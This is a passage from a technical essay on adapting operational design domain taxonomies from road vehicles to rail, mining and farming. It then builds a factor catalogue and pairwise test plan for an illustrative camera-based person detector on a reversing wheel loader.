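The KIT taxonomy has a fourth top-level class, "operational conditions", because train drivers have duties beyond driving. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon compared a German list of those duties with the driving task as SAE J3016 defines it for road vehicles. Driving, shunting, and watching the track and signals had counterparts on the road, but they found none for supervising the doors, monitoring the train, talking to dispatchers and passengers, diagnosing faults, and preparing or parking the train. The new class lists these tasks alongside the scope of operation, such as shunting or passenger traffic. A system designed only for shunting is then outside its ODD if someone uses it to carry passengers.

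They also extended the existing classes. Stations and accidents became branches of scenery, with accidents including fires, derailed vehicles, fallen trees and an e-scooter on the track. A few additions matter mainly because they affect the sensor image. The track bed may have little influence on how a train drives, but an unfamiliar surface can produce an unusual image. Some rails are white instead of steel-grey or rusty, and a system that finds the track by the look of its rails may never have encountered a white one. For the loader, the equivalent is the background behind a person, which could be pale dry gravel, dark wet gravel or a concrete slab.

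Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, add the capabilities of the system and of the people who work with it to the ODD description. They call the result an "operational design condition", a term that ISO 34503 also uses in its annex. They argue that a train can be inside its ODD and still be dangerous because its sensors fail to perceive something or a person misunderstands the system. Giving sensors a separate heading addresses the first problem. To address the second, the loader's team would also have to record what the driver needs to understand, such as the message that the function is unavailable in poor light.

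Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues took most of their additions from ISO 17757. The central one is the autonomous operating zone, an area with controlled access in which machines may run by themselves. The checklist covers how the mine closes off this zone, with chains and signs or with geofences, light curtains and tags. It also covers who may enter: monitored vehicles, monitored people, or unmonitored people and vehicles with an escort. Other entries cover emergency exits, tunnel lights, ventilation, electrical supply and the size of the load, since a large one can touch the tunnel roof or the cables there.

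ODD-UM has no class for work activities. Loading, dumping and charging appear as areas under "fixed road structures", so a machine's task is recorded by its location. This is practical in a mine with fixed loading points, but works less well for people, who may kneel beside a machine anywhere. The taxonomy also distinguishes between monitored and unmonitored people, which does not help a camera recognise either group.

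Farm work such as harvesting changes the field, whereas a car leaves a road much as it was. Felske and colleagues describe such a change by a starting attribute, a condition that triggers it and an end attribute. In one of their examples, a crop 70 cm high becomes 20 cm high when it meets the cutter bar. Crop height can matter because tall crops hide people from a camera.

They write scenarios using the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving, and add a seventh layer for the agricultural process.

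| Layer | Content | On the loader (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geometry, topology and state of the ground | Gravel yard with a ramp |
| 2 | Infrastructure | Floodlights, weighbridge |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Trench for a new drain |
| 4 | Objects | Fitter, parked lorry |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Dusk, drizzle |
| 6 | Digital information | None, since the camera works alone |
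| 7 | Process, which can permanently change the other layers | Loader removes the stockpile that hid the fitter |

The seventh layer requires the scenario writer to consider that the stockpile was 3 m high in the morning and knee-high by the afternoon, so it hid a standing person at first and later only someone crouching. Without this layer, the writer would probably place the stockpile once and leave its size unchanged.

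### Changing the scales and units

Road classes can be too coarse at the distances at which a machine works. As Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon report, ISO 34503 sorts snowfall by visibility: light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. Suppose the loader's team used the same limits for dust. The meteorological optical range, which the KIT researchers mention as a possible measure for particles, is the distance V over which the air lets through 5% of a light beam. Over a shorter distance d, the fraction that gets through is

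T = 0.05^(d/V)

For a person 6 m from the camera, T is about 96% at a visibility of 500 m, 70% at 50 m and 17% at 10 m. The person's contrast with the background falls roughly in proportion to T. The heaviest class includes both 50 m and 10 m, although these conditions are very different for the camera, while the lighter classes describe dust that would hardly affect it. The loader's scale should therefore divide the range below 100 m.

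The road scale's light classes are also too broad for the loader. Day is above 2,000 lux, night is below 1 lux, and twilight covers everything in between, including the loader's limit of 20 lux. The team should replace the class names with illuminance measured behind the machine, which also includes light from floodlights.

Sometimes it is better to measure something else. The KIT taxonomy includes humidity because it can affect a train's braking, but Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon could not find meaningful limits for it and recommend "low, middle, high". ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for each attribute, which these words do not provide. The grip between wheel and rail would be a measure closer to the hazard. For the loader, the corresponding measure is its deceleration on wet clay rather than the amount of rain.

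Machine dimensions change too. Felske and colleagues note that farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop in a short distance, but that a towed sprayer may be more than 48 m wide. A camera that watches only the tractor's path would miss a person 20 m to the side who is about to be hit by the sprayer's boom.

*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) uses a different kind of scale. Al-Shareefy and colleagues needed an ODD for a drone and found that road taxonomies lacked airspace classes, weather at different altitudes and bird strikes. Their taxonomy for land and air first separates natural from man-made surroundings, then grades conditions from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). The grades make it easy to compare sites, but a yard could receive a D for low sun or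 for dust, and a tester who knows only the grade cannot reproduce either. The separate entries for noise and interference are more useful to the loader's team because they prompt questions about flashing beacons and welding arcs.

### Starting from accidents

EMESRT dates from 2006. It aims to influence how manufacturers design and build mining equipment (Egan, 2023, *ICMM ICSV Update*). The trade magazine International Mining reports that six global mining companies founded it. The magazine also reports that a South African commission had already identified haulage and transport as the second-largest category of mine accidents in 1995.

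EMESRT's Performance Requirement 5A (PR-5A) covers systems that prevent collisions between vehicles, people and equipment. As Felske and colleagues describe it, PR-5A starts with potential unwanted events, such as a vehicle hitting a person, and illustrates them in scenario storyboards. The scenarios include tailgating, a blind approach, a pedestrian entering a work area and work in a congested zone. Each storyboard describes how the system should behave, how it might fail and which environmental conditions could affect it. According to International Mining, there are 24 surface scenarios.

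PR-5A also relates these scenes to nine levels of control. The top three are technical systems that make the operator aware of a situation (7), advise the operator (8) or intervene (9). Moughler, in *Earthmoving and Mining Equipment Briefing*, summarises the approach for Caterpillar as getting levels 1 to 6 right, then using levels 7 to 9 for the remaining risk. In the yard, a fenced walkway would be installed before any camera. A screen behind the driver's seat would be at level 7, a buzzer at level 8 and an automatic stop at level 9. The same storyboard of a pedestrian behind the loader would therefore need a different expected reaction for each product.

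Storyboards show the order of events and the required response, which an attribute list lacks. They are also easy to discuss with loader drivers. However, even 24 scenes leave out most combinations of light, clothing and posture. It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods by starting with a storyboard, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a stockpile", and using the taxonomy to vary everything the picture leaves open.

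### Checking the list against scenarios

Felske and colleagues use scenarios to correct the ODD as well as to test the machine. They start with a use case, such as cultivating a stubble field, derive a first ODD and a set of scenarios from it, and compare the two. If a scenario crosses a limit of the ODD, they change the scenario or the limit. If no scenario covers some part of the ODD, they write one, or remove that part when the machine cannot support it. After each change they go back to the functional requirements, the system's capabilities and the hazard analysis. They stop when they can't find another scenario that would require a change.

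Their default combines ASAM's two modes by making the ODD as a whole restrictive but each attribute it mentions permissive until the ODD's author narrows it.

An invented autonomous tractor that must detect people illustrates the process. The first ODD allows fields anywhere in Europe but excludes rain, snowfall and hail. A scenario in the Austrian foothills leads to a 10% slope limit. Another, on a snow-covered field, shows that excluding snowfall did not exclude snow on the ground. Dense fog in Denmark prompts a minimum visibility of 50 m, and the variety of conditions across Europe leads to a decision to begin with Germany alone.

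In one hypothetical scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. Felske and colleagues exclude people 2 m tall or more from the ODD, because the imagined algorithm might mistake them for trees. This shows how the method can go wrong. Nobody can keep tall people away from a field, so the exclusion makes the ODD consistent without protecting anyone. The right response is to improve the detector, or to keep everybody out if possible.

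Their second example, a combine harvester, accounts for people better. The initial use case allows people in the field only inside machinery. After considering scenarios with a dog walker and a group of spectators, Felske and colleagues conclude that this rule cannot be enforced under normal conditions, so they add people to the ODD, both with and without objects such as umbrellas. The loader's manufacturer should add visiting lorry drivers to its ODD in the same way, regardless of the sign at the gate.

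### How well the adaptations have been tested

None of the evidence amounts to a trial in which an adapted taxonomy had to prove that it was complete.

| Work | How its authors tested it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon | No test of the finished taxonomy; they drew on experience with shunting locomotives | Untested proposal |
| Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues | Industrial partners filled in the checklist for one mine tunnel | Checklist review |
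| Felske and colleagues | They applied their own method to two simplified, invented use cases | Demonstration |
| EMESRT's PR-5A | The storyboards provide a basis for tests, but Felske and colleagues report no results | Basis for a trial |

The mining review is the most informative because people other than the researchers used the checklist. Autonomous haulers were to run through the partners' tunnel, which connected an ore extraction site with a gravel store. The partners ticked geofences, tags, central traffic control and a single lane for both directions. This led them to ask how many machines fit into a meeting zone, how the machines would detect a geofence and how to manage unmonitored people safely. This is good evidence that the checklist prompts useful questions. However, nobody compared using the checklist with working without one, or compared it with conditions recorded in the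 tunnel, and Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues call for more case studies and expert opinion.

The farming demonstration is weaker than it looks because Felske and colleagues wrote both the ODD and the scenarios that corrected it, so any condition they did not think of would be missing from both. They acknowledge that the examples are highly simplified and not meant to produce a usable ODD. A tired team will also reach their stopping rule sooner, because the rule depends on the scenario writers' imagination.

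High ratings from users don't show that a taxonomy is complete either. TRL presented its framework to more than 30 stakeholders from the construction industry, who gave it 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. They were rating the levels of automation, and a list that is easy to understand can still omit cases such as crouching fitters.

### Whether work activity has to be added

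The adaptations represent work in four ways. The KIT taxonomy gives it a separate class, ODD-UM represents it as places, Ag-ODD treats it as a process that changes the field, and PR-5A leaves it in the storyboards. This suggests that work does not need a separate class, although information about it may still be necessary.

TRL's two example machines illustrate when it is needed. A compactor has a tightly defined role, so its ODD can state the activity once. An excavator's activity varies, and TRL expects manufacturers to automate the machine one function at a time. A camera that works while the excavator is digging may be useless when the raised arm blocks its view. The loader is more like the excavator, since it digs into stockpiles, carries gravel and fills lorries.

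Even an activity that varies belongs in the description only if it affects the function. Talking to passengers is part of a train's work, but it does not change a forward-facing camera's view or the train's stopping distance, so a team adapting the KIT taxonomy for a person-detection function can leave it out. Cutting a crop changes the view, reversing in a tight curve changes the path, and filling a lorry brings its driver into the yard on foot. These activities each need an entry as a class, a place or a process.

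The taxonomies cover the activities of the people to be detected in much less detail. KIT's lists types of agent and, for pedestrians, density and flow. ODD-UM includes whether the mine monitors people, and Ag-ODD's harvesting example includes whether they carry something. A team working from these attributes alone could overlook that someone may be lying under a machine. A machine that only drives can still run over a person who is working, so people's activities have to be added even when the machine's are not.

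### The loader's adapted list

The loader's team drops lanes and road markings, junctions, roundabouts, toll plazas, level crossings and school zones from the road taxonomy because the yard has none of them. It also drops traffic signals, traffic flow, data connections and positioning because they cannot affect a camera that works alone. It keeps slope, ground surface, rain, particles and light, but gives particles and light new scales. Snow stays in the taxonomy but is outside the ODD.

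The additions are illustrative, like the loader itself, and most of them apply an idea from another industry.

| Heading | Added for the yard | Idea adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Fitters, visiting lorry drivers, people whom nobody expected | Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues; Felske and colleagues |
| Actors | Life-size pictures of people on signs and lorries | The loader's own need to avoid false stops |
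| Activities of people | Checking a hose, greasing, guiding a lorry, carrying a sheet of plywood | Talks with the people on site |
| Activities of the machine | Reversing straight or in a curve, clearing a stockpile, filling a lorry | EMESRT's storyboards |
| Environment | Stockpiles, hopper, wash bay, service area | Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues |
| Environment | Changes that the work causes, such as ruts, raised dust and shrinking stockpiles | Felske and colleagues |
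| Environment | Colour and wetness of the ground behind a person | Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon |
| Environment | Flashing beacons and welding arcs | Al-Shareefy and colleagues |
| Sensors | Dust on the lens, a bent camera bracket | The loader's own camera |

The team can then put the list through one round of the farming check. Suppose a yard worker proposes a scenario in which, at dusk, a lorry driver walks out of the wash bay behind the reversing loader to ask where to tip, while a floodlight shines towards the camera through water drops on its lens. The list already includes the driver, the wash bay and the poor light, but not the water drops, because the team had thought only of dust. The direction of the floodlight is also missing, and illuminance behind the machine does not show whether a lamp is dazzling the camera. The team adds both and asks for another scenario.

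## Building the factor catalogue

The entry "rain" in the loader's adapted taxonomy is too broad to be much use to a test team, because rain affects the detection of a person in several ways. Drops on the lens bend the light and blur parts of the picture. Drops in the air lower the contrast and show up as bright streaks under a floodlight. Wet gravel turns dark, so a dark jacket no longer stands out against it, and puddles reflect the lamps. These effects last for different lengths of time. Ten minutes after a shower the air is clear again, but the lens may still be wet, and the ground can stay dark until the afternoon. If the team only distinguishes "rain" from "no rain", it will not know which effect caused a miss.

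One taxonomy entry can produce several factors, and separate entries can also be combined into one. ISO 34503 lists dust and rain separately, but in the air both reduce the contrast between a person and the ground, so the team can list them as levels of one factor, airborne matter. Some entries produce no factor. For example, the slope of the ramp changes the stopping distance, but a person on it looks much the same to the camera.

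### Down from the domain, up from the sensor

Germany's machinery association, the VDMA, faces the same task for farm machines. Happich, Grever and Schöning (2025) report in *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* that participants at a VDMA workshop in early 2024 examined the test cases in ISO 18497, the safety standard for automated farm machinery, and found them insufficient for bringing autonomous machines safely to market. The VDMA then set up a working group on testing sensors that detect people. Its members include machine builders, sensor makers, researchers and testers, and the group wants its results to become at least an ISO technical specification.

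Happich and colleagues work in two directions. Working top-down, they start from the ODD and look for conditions that influence detection. This should produce a "detection-centered attribute list", which reduces entries such as crop type, soil condition and field topology to a few features that matter to the sensors. Working bottom-up, they start from existing standards and the physical principle by which a sensor measures. This produces a list of features to test, with measurement parameters, accuracy requirements and specifications for test objects. They note that IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, mostly concerns indoor industrial uses, while IEC TS 62998 deals with outdoor ones.

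For the loader, the downward route starts with the gravel yard, moves to its stockpiles, and then to a stockpile that hides a person's legs. The upward route starts with what a camera needs to show a person: enough light without saturation, enough contrast, enough pixels and an unobstructed view. Contrast depends on clothing, background and airborne matter, and the number of pixels depends on distance.

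Both lists are worth making because each exposes gaps in the other. A lamp that flickers at mains frequency can appear dark in one camera image and bright in the next. If the upward list includes flicker but the domain description does not specify the lamp type, somebody has to inspect the yard's floodlights.

Happich and colleagues describe both lists as work in progress, and the downward list has no standardised farming ODD to start from. They also warn that the tests become harder to standardise as conditions get closer to those of a real field.

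### Guide words along the imaging chain

A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry for finding unforeseen faults. Engineers combine each parameter of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words like "no", "more" or "reverse", then work out what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They treated vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium, meets objects and reaches an observer, whose optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. They counted anything that loses information on the way as a hazard. They divided this chain into seven locations: light sources, medium, single objects, groups of objects, optics, electronics and algorithm. Pairing the 52 parameters across these locations with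 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. The experts derived 947 meaningful entries from these, since one combination can have several meanings. The work took them a year.

A machine builder does not have to repeat that year, because the list is public. These entries from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* fit the loader:

| Entry | Location, guide word and parameter | On the loader (illustrative) | Factor |
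|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Light sources, part of, number | One floodlight has failed | Light |
| 45 | Light sources, in front of, position | Low sun shines into the camera | Light |
| 240 | Medium, more, particles | The wheels raise dust | Airborne matter |
| 267 | Medium, close, particles | Dirt directly in front of the camera hides a person | Lens state |
| 299 | Object, remote, position | A distant person covers only a few pixels | Distance |
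| 321 | Object, part of, size | A stockpile hides a person's legs | Occlusion |
| 346 | Object, more, orientation | A fitter lies beside the machine | Posture |

Much of the list is irrelevant to a gravel yard. One entry, for example, concerns the relativistic effects of a fast-moving light source. Zendel and colleagues also had to filter the list when they applied it to stereo vision, which calculates distances from the images of two cameras. Six experts discarded 552 entries as not applicable and could not decide on another 106, which left 289. They then searched three well-known stereo datasets for these hazards. The road dataset KITTI contained the most, with 76 of the 289. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. The loader's team can make the same count for its own training and test pictures.

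Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards increase stereo error. They marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In every combination of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error as the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

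This is decent evidence that guide words help experts find difficult parts of a picture. It does not transfer directly to the loader, because an area without texture is a known problem for stereo vision but may be harmless for a network that detects people. KITTI's results are also erratic, since fewer than half of its pixels have a reference distance. The team should use the checklist to find candidate factors and determine separately which ones matter.

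### Causes in the sensor, the surroundings and the target

A list of several hundred hazards has to be organised, and the car industry sorts hazards by where they arise. ISO 34502, the standard for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways, defines a risk factor as a condition in a scenario that increases the probability or severity of harm (ISO, 2022). Engineers look for these factors and build critical scenarios around them. At this stage they consider only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. They leave out the weaknesses of a trained classifier because ISO assigns those to a separate analysis that starts from the system itself.

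That division exists so that the results can be reused for any vehicle in the same surroundings. Low sun is a physical problem for every camera, but a crouching fitter is a problem only for a network trained on few images of crouching people. A team that used only the scenario-based half of the method for the loader could therefore easily miss posture.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) is more detailed, grouping the causes of perception disturbances into vehicle and sensor, surrounding environment, and recognition target. For each type of sensor, a matrix sets these causes against the ways a disturbance can arise and rates each effect as small, medium or large. The camera matrix has a column for targets that are "not in learning data", where the crouching fitter belongs.

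Several of its ratings bear on the loader. Mud and dust on the sensor surface have a large effect, both when they hide part of the image and when the software mistakes them for something else. Water has a medium effect in both cases but a large one when drops refract the light. Reflections inside the lens from a very bright lamp also have a large effect. So does turning in a tight radius, whereas driving fast in a straight line has only a small effect. This supports including the loader's manoeuvre, which a team might otherwise consider irrelevant to a camera.

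The upward route has to start from a particular measuring principle because the same condition can affect sensors differently. In the matrices for other sensors, dense fog has a small effect on radar but a large one on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The ratings are for road vehicles and do not measure how many detections a driver would lose. Some rows are based on a camera behind a windscreen with a wiper. The loader's lens is exposed at the dirty end of the machine and nobody wipes it during a shift, so the team has good reason to take the rating for mud at least as seriously as a car maker does.

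### From the accident back to its conditions

A fault tree works backwards from the accident, whereas guide words follow the light from its source. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a fault tree to derive the ODD of a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

The engineer puts the hazard at the top of a fault tree and lists the events that can cause it, joining them with an AND gate if all must occur together or an OR gate if one is enough. The engineer then breaks down each event in the same way until it cannot be split further, and attaches the operating conditions that can bring it about. These conditions become ODD attributes. For the parking car, the conditions attached to "detection of the object" are rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, vehicle speed and road curvature.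 Those attached to braking are speed and wet, snow-covered or sandy surfaces.

A short version for the loader might look like this:

```
Loader strikes a person
  AND  a person is in its path
  AND  the loader does not stop in time
         OR  the image does not show the person
               (occlusion, light, lens state)
         OR  the software does not recognise the person
               (posture, clothing, background)
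         OR  the decision stage discards the detection
               (airborne matter, manoeuvre)
         OR  the detection comes too late
               (distance, movement of the person)
         OR  the brakes take too long
               (ground surface, speed)
```

The fourth line from the bottom and the last branch are the useful part, because someone who follows the light from lamp to lens is unlikely to think of timing or brakes. Instead of varying the ground surface in every test, the team can calculate the stopping distance for the worst permitted surface and require detection at that distance. The tree contains only causes somebody already knows, so it complements the guide words but does not replace them.

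Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let a program learn the limits of the attributes from simulation runs. An engineer has to read the output, because the published rules can contradict each other. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD in certain light, fog and sun conditions. The next puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside the ODD in the same conditions if there is little rain. In those conditions, both rules apply at 60 km/h in light rain.

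### What Fraunhofer IKS specified for its data

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a detector that the researchers are developing at Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich. It monitors the area around a robot arm in a production hall. The arm must stop for people but carry on for driverless transport vehicles. Nobody can define a human exactly enough for a program to check, so the researchers regard the specification of the data as the closest thing to a specification of the function.

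They based the structure of their ODD on PAS 1883 and took limits from existing standards: IEC 60721-1 and IEC 60654-1 for the surroundings, ISO 7250-1 for body measurements, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work beside people, for speeds. Every element of the ODD has the same fields. The element for human movement sets limits of 1,600 mm/s for walking, 2,000 mm/s for arms and legs, and 2,000 mm/s² for acceleration. Another field records the assumption that these limits hold for everyone the function protects.

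The loader's team should copy that last field, because the team's figure of 1.5 m/s for a person walking towards the machine is also an assumption. At 1.6 m/s, the person would cover another 0.14 m before the loader stops, and a running person would cover far more.

Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles. The researchers look for scenes in which common detectors struggle, record more of them and label the people and vehicles. They warn against accidental patterns in the data, such as all the good examples coming from daytime and all the bad ones from night. If all the pictures of crouching fitters in the yard came from the evening service round, a team could not tell whether the network had trouble with the posture or the light.

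The test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, of whom the detector missed 1,897, or 25%. The set deliberately includes many difficult scenes, so this rate is not an estimate for an ordinary shift. Kurzidem and colleagues sort the critical situations into three groups: occlusion, such as a person behind the box they are carrying; unusual poses, such as somebody tying a shoe; and unexpected appearance, such as a fire protection suit. They report only an overall miss rate, so it is unclear which group has the highest.

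A calculation in the same paper shows why such groups matter. If the detector misses a person in 25.18% of frames, the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million. This is below the researchers' limit of 10⁻⁵, although that limit applies to dangerous failures per hour rather than per nine frames. They note that the result holds only if the frames are statistically independent, and somebody tying a shoe looks nearly the same in all nine. Most factors in a catalogue persist in this way from one image to the next, so waiting for more images does little to counter them.

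### Measured evidence on clothing and light

Most factors are included on the basis of expert judgement. Clothing and light are better documented because the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has tested them. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar. The mannequin crossed from the near or the far side, in 0, 10 or 20 lux of road lighting, and wore one of four outfits: black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. These combinations gave 24 conditions with low beams, and two further conditions used high beams and black clothing. Each car had up to three trials per condition, for a total of 167 trials across the three cars.

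The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the trials, but the differences between them were enormous. The Subaru collided in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The Honda never braked for the jacket or the strips, although it did brake for black and white clothing once there was some road lighting. The Mazda's average reduction in speed with low beams depended on both factors:

| Clothing on the mannequin (Mazda) | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
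|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips at the joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket improved the Mazda's detection at 0 lux but worsened it at 20 lux, so the effect of each factor depends on the level of the other. The results also do not carry over from one system to another, since the Honda did not detect the jacket's wearer at any light level.

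Kidd and Spivey tested three cars with few repetitions, so they give only descriptive figures. Their reflective strips were on black clothing, whereas roadworkers wear them on fluorescent material, and they leave open whether strips on fluorescent material also confuse a detector. A later test by the motoring organisation AAA partly addresses this question, because it used the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

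According to earlier work cited by Kidd and Spivey, cars that brake automatically for pedestrians have 27% fewer police-reported pedestrian crashes, but this benefit does not appear on unlit roads at night.

For the loader, this is enough to put both factors in the catalogue and to include high-visibility clothing as a level, even though it may seem an easy case because people wear it to be seen. Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so its effect on the loader will depend on how close the reversing lamp is to the camera.

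### Setting levels

Each level needs a unit and a specified place of measurement. The loader's ODD requires 20 lux on the ground, but Kidd and Spivey measured their 20 lux at a height of 1.5 m. Under a single floodlight the two readings can differ a good deal, so the catalogue has to state where the tester holds the meter. Class names also differ between scales. ISO 34503 calls 20 lux twilight, while Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance call it a "very dark day".

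The team then divides the range of each factor into classes within which it expects the function to behave uniformly. Testers call this equivalence partitioning. One representative of each class stands for all the others, because testing every possible input would be impossible. Zendel and colleagues calculate that even a small greyscale image of 640 × 480 pixels has about 10 to the power of 739,811 possible versions. They also point out that nobody can describe mathematically all the images that show a tree. The loader's team therefore defines its classes by conditions in the yard, using lux, metres and postures, instead of by image content. It then has to assume that the function behaves uniformly within each class.

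The IIHS trials show how such an assumption can fail. "Reflective clothing" sounds like one class, but the Mazda braked for the jacket and did not respond to the strips. A simple check is to test two quite different members of a class early on, such as a fitter squatting facing the camera and one bending over with his back to it. The team splits the class if the results clearly differ, and can merge two neighbouring classes if they always give the same result.

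Limits of the ODD make good levels because the function has to work there and conditions are likely to be difficult for it. The loader's 20 lux limit is an example. The team lists the 12 lux test separately because it is outside the ODD. Testing only the two ends of a range is risky, however, because the worst point may lie between them. A camera may work well in daylight and under floodlights but poorly at dusk, while it switches between exposure settings.

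The levels for distance can be derived from the hazard. If a person is not approaching the loader, the function must detect them at a distance of at least 2.7 m, or 3.2 m with the required margin of 0.5 m. The team sets the first level slightly above this, at 3.5 m. For a person walking towards the loader, the figure is 5.3 m, so the team sets the second level at 6 m. The third level is 10 m, the maximum distance in the specification. If the camera has 1,280 pixels spread evenly across a horizontal angle of 120°, a person 0.5 m wide covers about 87 pixels at 3.5 m, 51 at 6 m and 31 at 10 m.

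These figures also show that a loader reversing at 10 km/h will hit a person who walks towards it from 3.5 m away, even if the function detects them at once. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association classes such events as foreseeable but not preventable, and expects the system to reduce the harm instead. In the yard, a lower speed near blind corners would be the better solution. The team would learn nothing about the camera from testing this pair of levels, so the pair does not belong in the test plan.

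### The loader's catalogue

All levels in this table are illustrative.

| Factor | Part of the split | Levels | Measured by | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | Actors | Standing; crouching; lying | Height of the body above the ground | Kurzidem and colleagues name unusual poses as a weakness |
| Clothing | Actors | Dark; high-visibility with reflective strips; dusty beige | Sample garments | Kidd and Spivey measured large effects |
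| Movement of the person | Activities | Still; walking across the path; walking towards the loader | Speed (0 or 1.5 m/s) and direction | Changes the time available for detection |
| Machine manoeuvre | Activities | Reversing straight; reversing in a tight curve | Steering angle, at 10 km/h | The path moves to the edge of the image |
| Light | Environment | 20 lux under floodlights; 10,000 lux, overcast; low sun in view | Lux on the ground; height of the sun (10°) | Kidd and Spivey measured an effect that varied with clothing |
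| Airborne matter | Environment | Clear; rain; dust | Rain in mm/h (7.6); visibility in dust (20 m) | Lowers contrast |
| Background | Environment | Pale dry gravel; dark wet gravel; parked machines | Reference photographs | The person may blend into it |
| Lens state | Sensors | Clean; dust film with water drops | Share of light blocked (10%) | The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association rates dirt and refraction by drops as large effects |
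| Distance | Relation of actor and sensor | 3.5 m; 6 m; 10 m | Metres from the rear edge | Sets the number of pixels and the time left to stop |
| Occlusion | Relation of actor and sensor | None; legs hidden; legs and torso hidden | Share of the silhouette hidden (0, 30, 60%) | Kurzidem and colleagues name it as a weakness |

Distance and occlusion do not fit under any single heading of the four-part split because both depend on where the person is relative to the camera. A stockpile, for example, hides a fitter's legs only from certain directions, and it hides less of him if the manufacturer mounts the camera half a metre higher. The team therefore has to review these two rows, but not the clothing row, after every change to the mounting. Background is a borderline case, since the camera's position determines what appears behind a person. It stays under environment because the yard limits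 what can appear there.

The occlusion levels specify which part of the body is hidden as well as how much. A heap of gravel that covers the legs leaves the head and shoulders visible, and the network may rely on those. A sheet of plywood can cover the same area but leave only the head and boots visible.

Two rows combine properties that a longer catalogue would separate. "Low sun in view" changes both the brightness and the direction of the light, so the catalogue doesn't include a floodlight shining into the lens at 20 lux, although a yard worker described that scene. The soiled lens has both dust and water drops on it, so if the function fails, the team has to repeat the trial with each alone. These properties are combined because every additional factor with three levels triples the number of possible combinations.

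The team leaves some candidate factors out of the catalogue. It omits a bent camera bracket because the strip of ground that drops out of view depends only on geometry and can be checked with a measuring tape. Welding arcs and flashing beacons are rare behind this loader, so the team decided to test each of them in a few single trials instead. It records the rejected candidates and the reasons in an appendix, because it may well need to reconsider one of them after a missed detection in later operation.

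## Choosing which combinations of factors to test

Eight factors in the loader's catalogue have three levels and two factors have two, which gives

3⁸ × 2² = 26,244 test conditions

At an illustrative ten minutes per trial, a team working eight hours a day would need about 547 days to run each condition once. The team can therefore test only a small selection, and it has to justify its choice to a notified body.

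### Removing impossible combinations

A person lying down cannot walk towards the loader or across its path. Excluding these two of the nine combinations of posture and movement leaves 20,412 conditions. The team has also excluded a person walking towards the loader from 3.5 m away, because that collision is unavoidable. This leaves 18,468 conditions.

Each rule needs a review, because nobody will notice later if it wrongly kept a test out of the plan. The rule about lying people holds on gravel, but on a concrete floor a fitter can lie on a wheeled creeper board and roll across the loader's path. The 3.5 m rule depends on speed. At 5 km/h the loader needs about 3.0 m, including margin, to stop for an approaching person, so the combination this rule excludes returns to the plan if the manufacturer lowers the speed limit. The team should note beside each rule the site or machine property it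 depends on.

Two more rules looked plausible but failed the review. The first excluded walking while crouched, but a fitter pointed out that he drags hoses across the yard bent double. The second excluded rain on pale, dry gravel, but gravel is still pale and dry during the first minute of a shower.

Software can help keep track of such dependencies. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a study that applied a dependency-based method to ODD elements from ISO 21448 and to a motorway cut-in scenario. The researchers report less analysis effort and fewer test cases, with no dependencies missed. The method still relies on someone stating each dependency correctly.

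### Pairwise coverage step by step

Pairwise coverage requires every two levels of different factors to occur together in at least one condition, unless the pair is impossible. "Crouching" and "soiled lens" form such a pair. The catalogue has 28 ways to choose two three-level factors, with nine pairs of levels each. It has 16 ways to choose a three-level and a two-level factor, with six pairs each, and the two two-level factors add four more:

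28 × 9 + 16 × 6 + 4 = 352 pairs

The two rules remove three of these pairs, leaving 349. Each condition fixes ten levels and therefore contains 45 pairs, so a short list of conditions can cover all 349.

A smaller case shows the principle. Four factors with three levels have 81 combinations and 54 pairs. Grömping (2025), in *Generalizing a Sherwood (2008) construction for mixed level covering arrays*, prints nine rows that contain every pair exactly once. With the letters A, B and C for the three levels of each factor, each row is a test condition and each column a factor:

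```
A A A A
B B B A
C C C A
A B C B
B C A B
C A B B
A C B C
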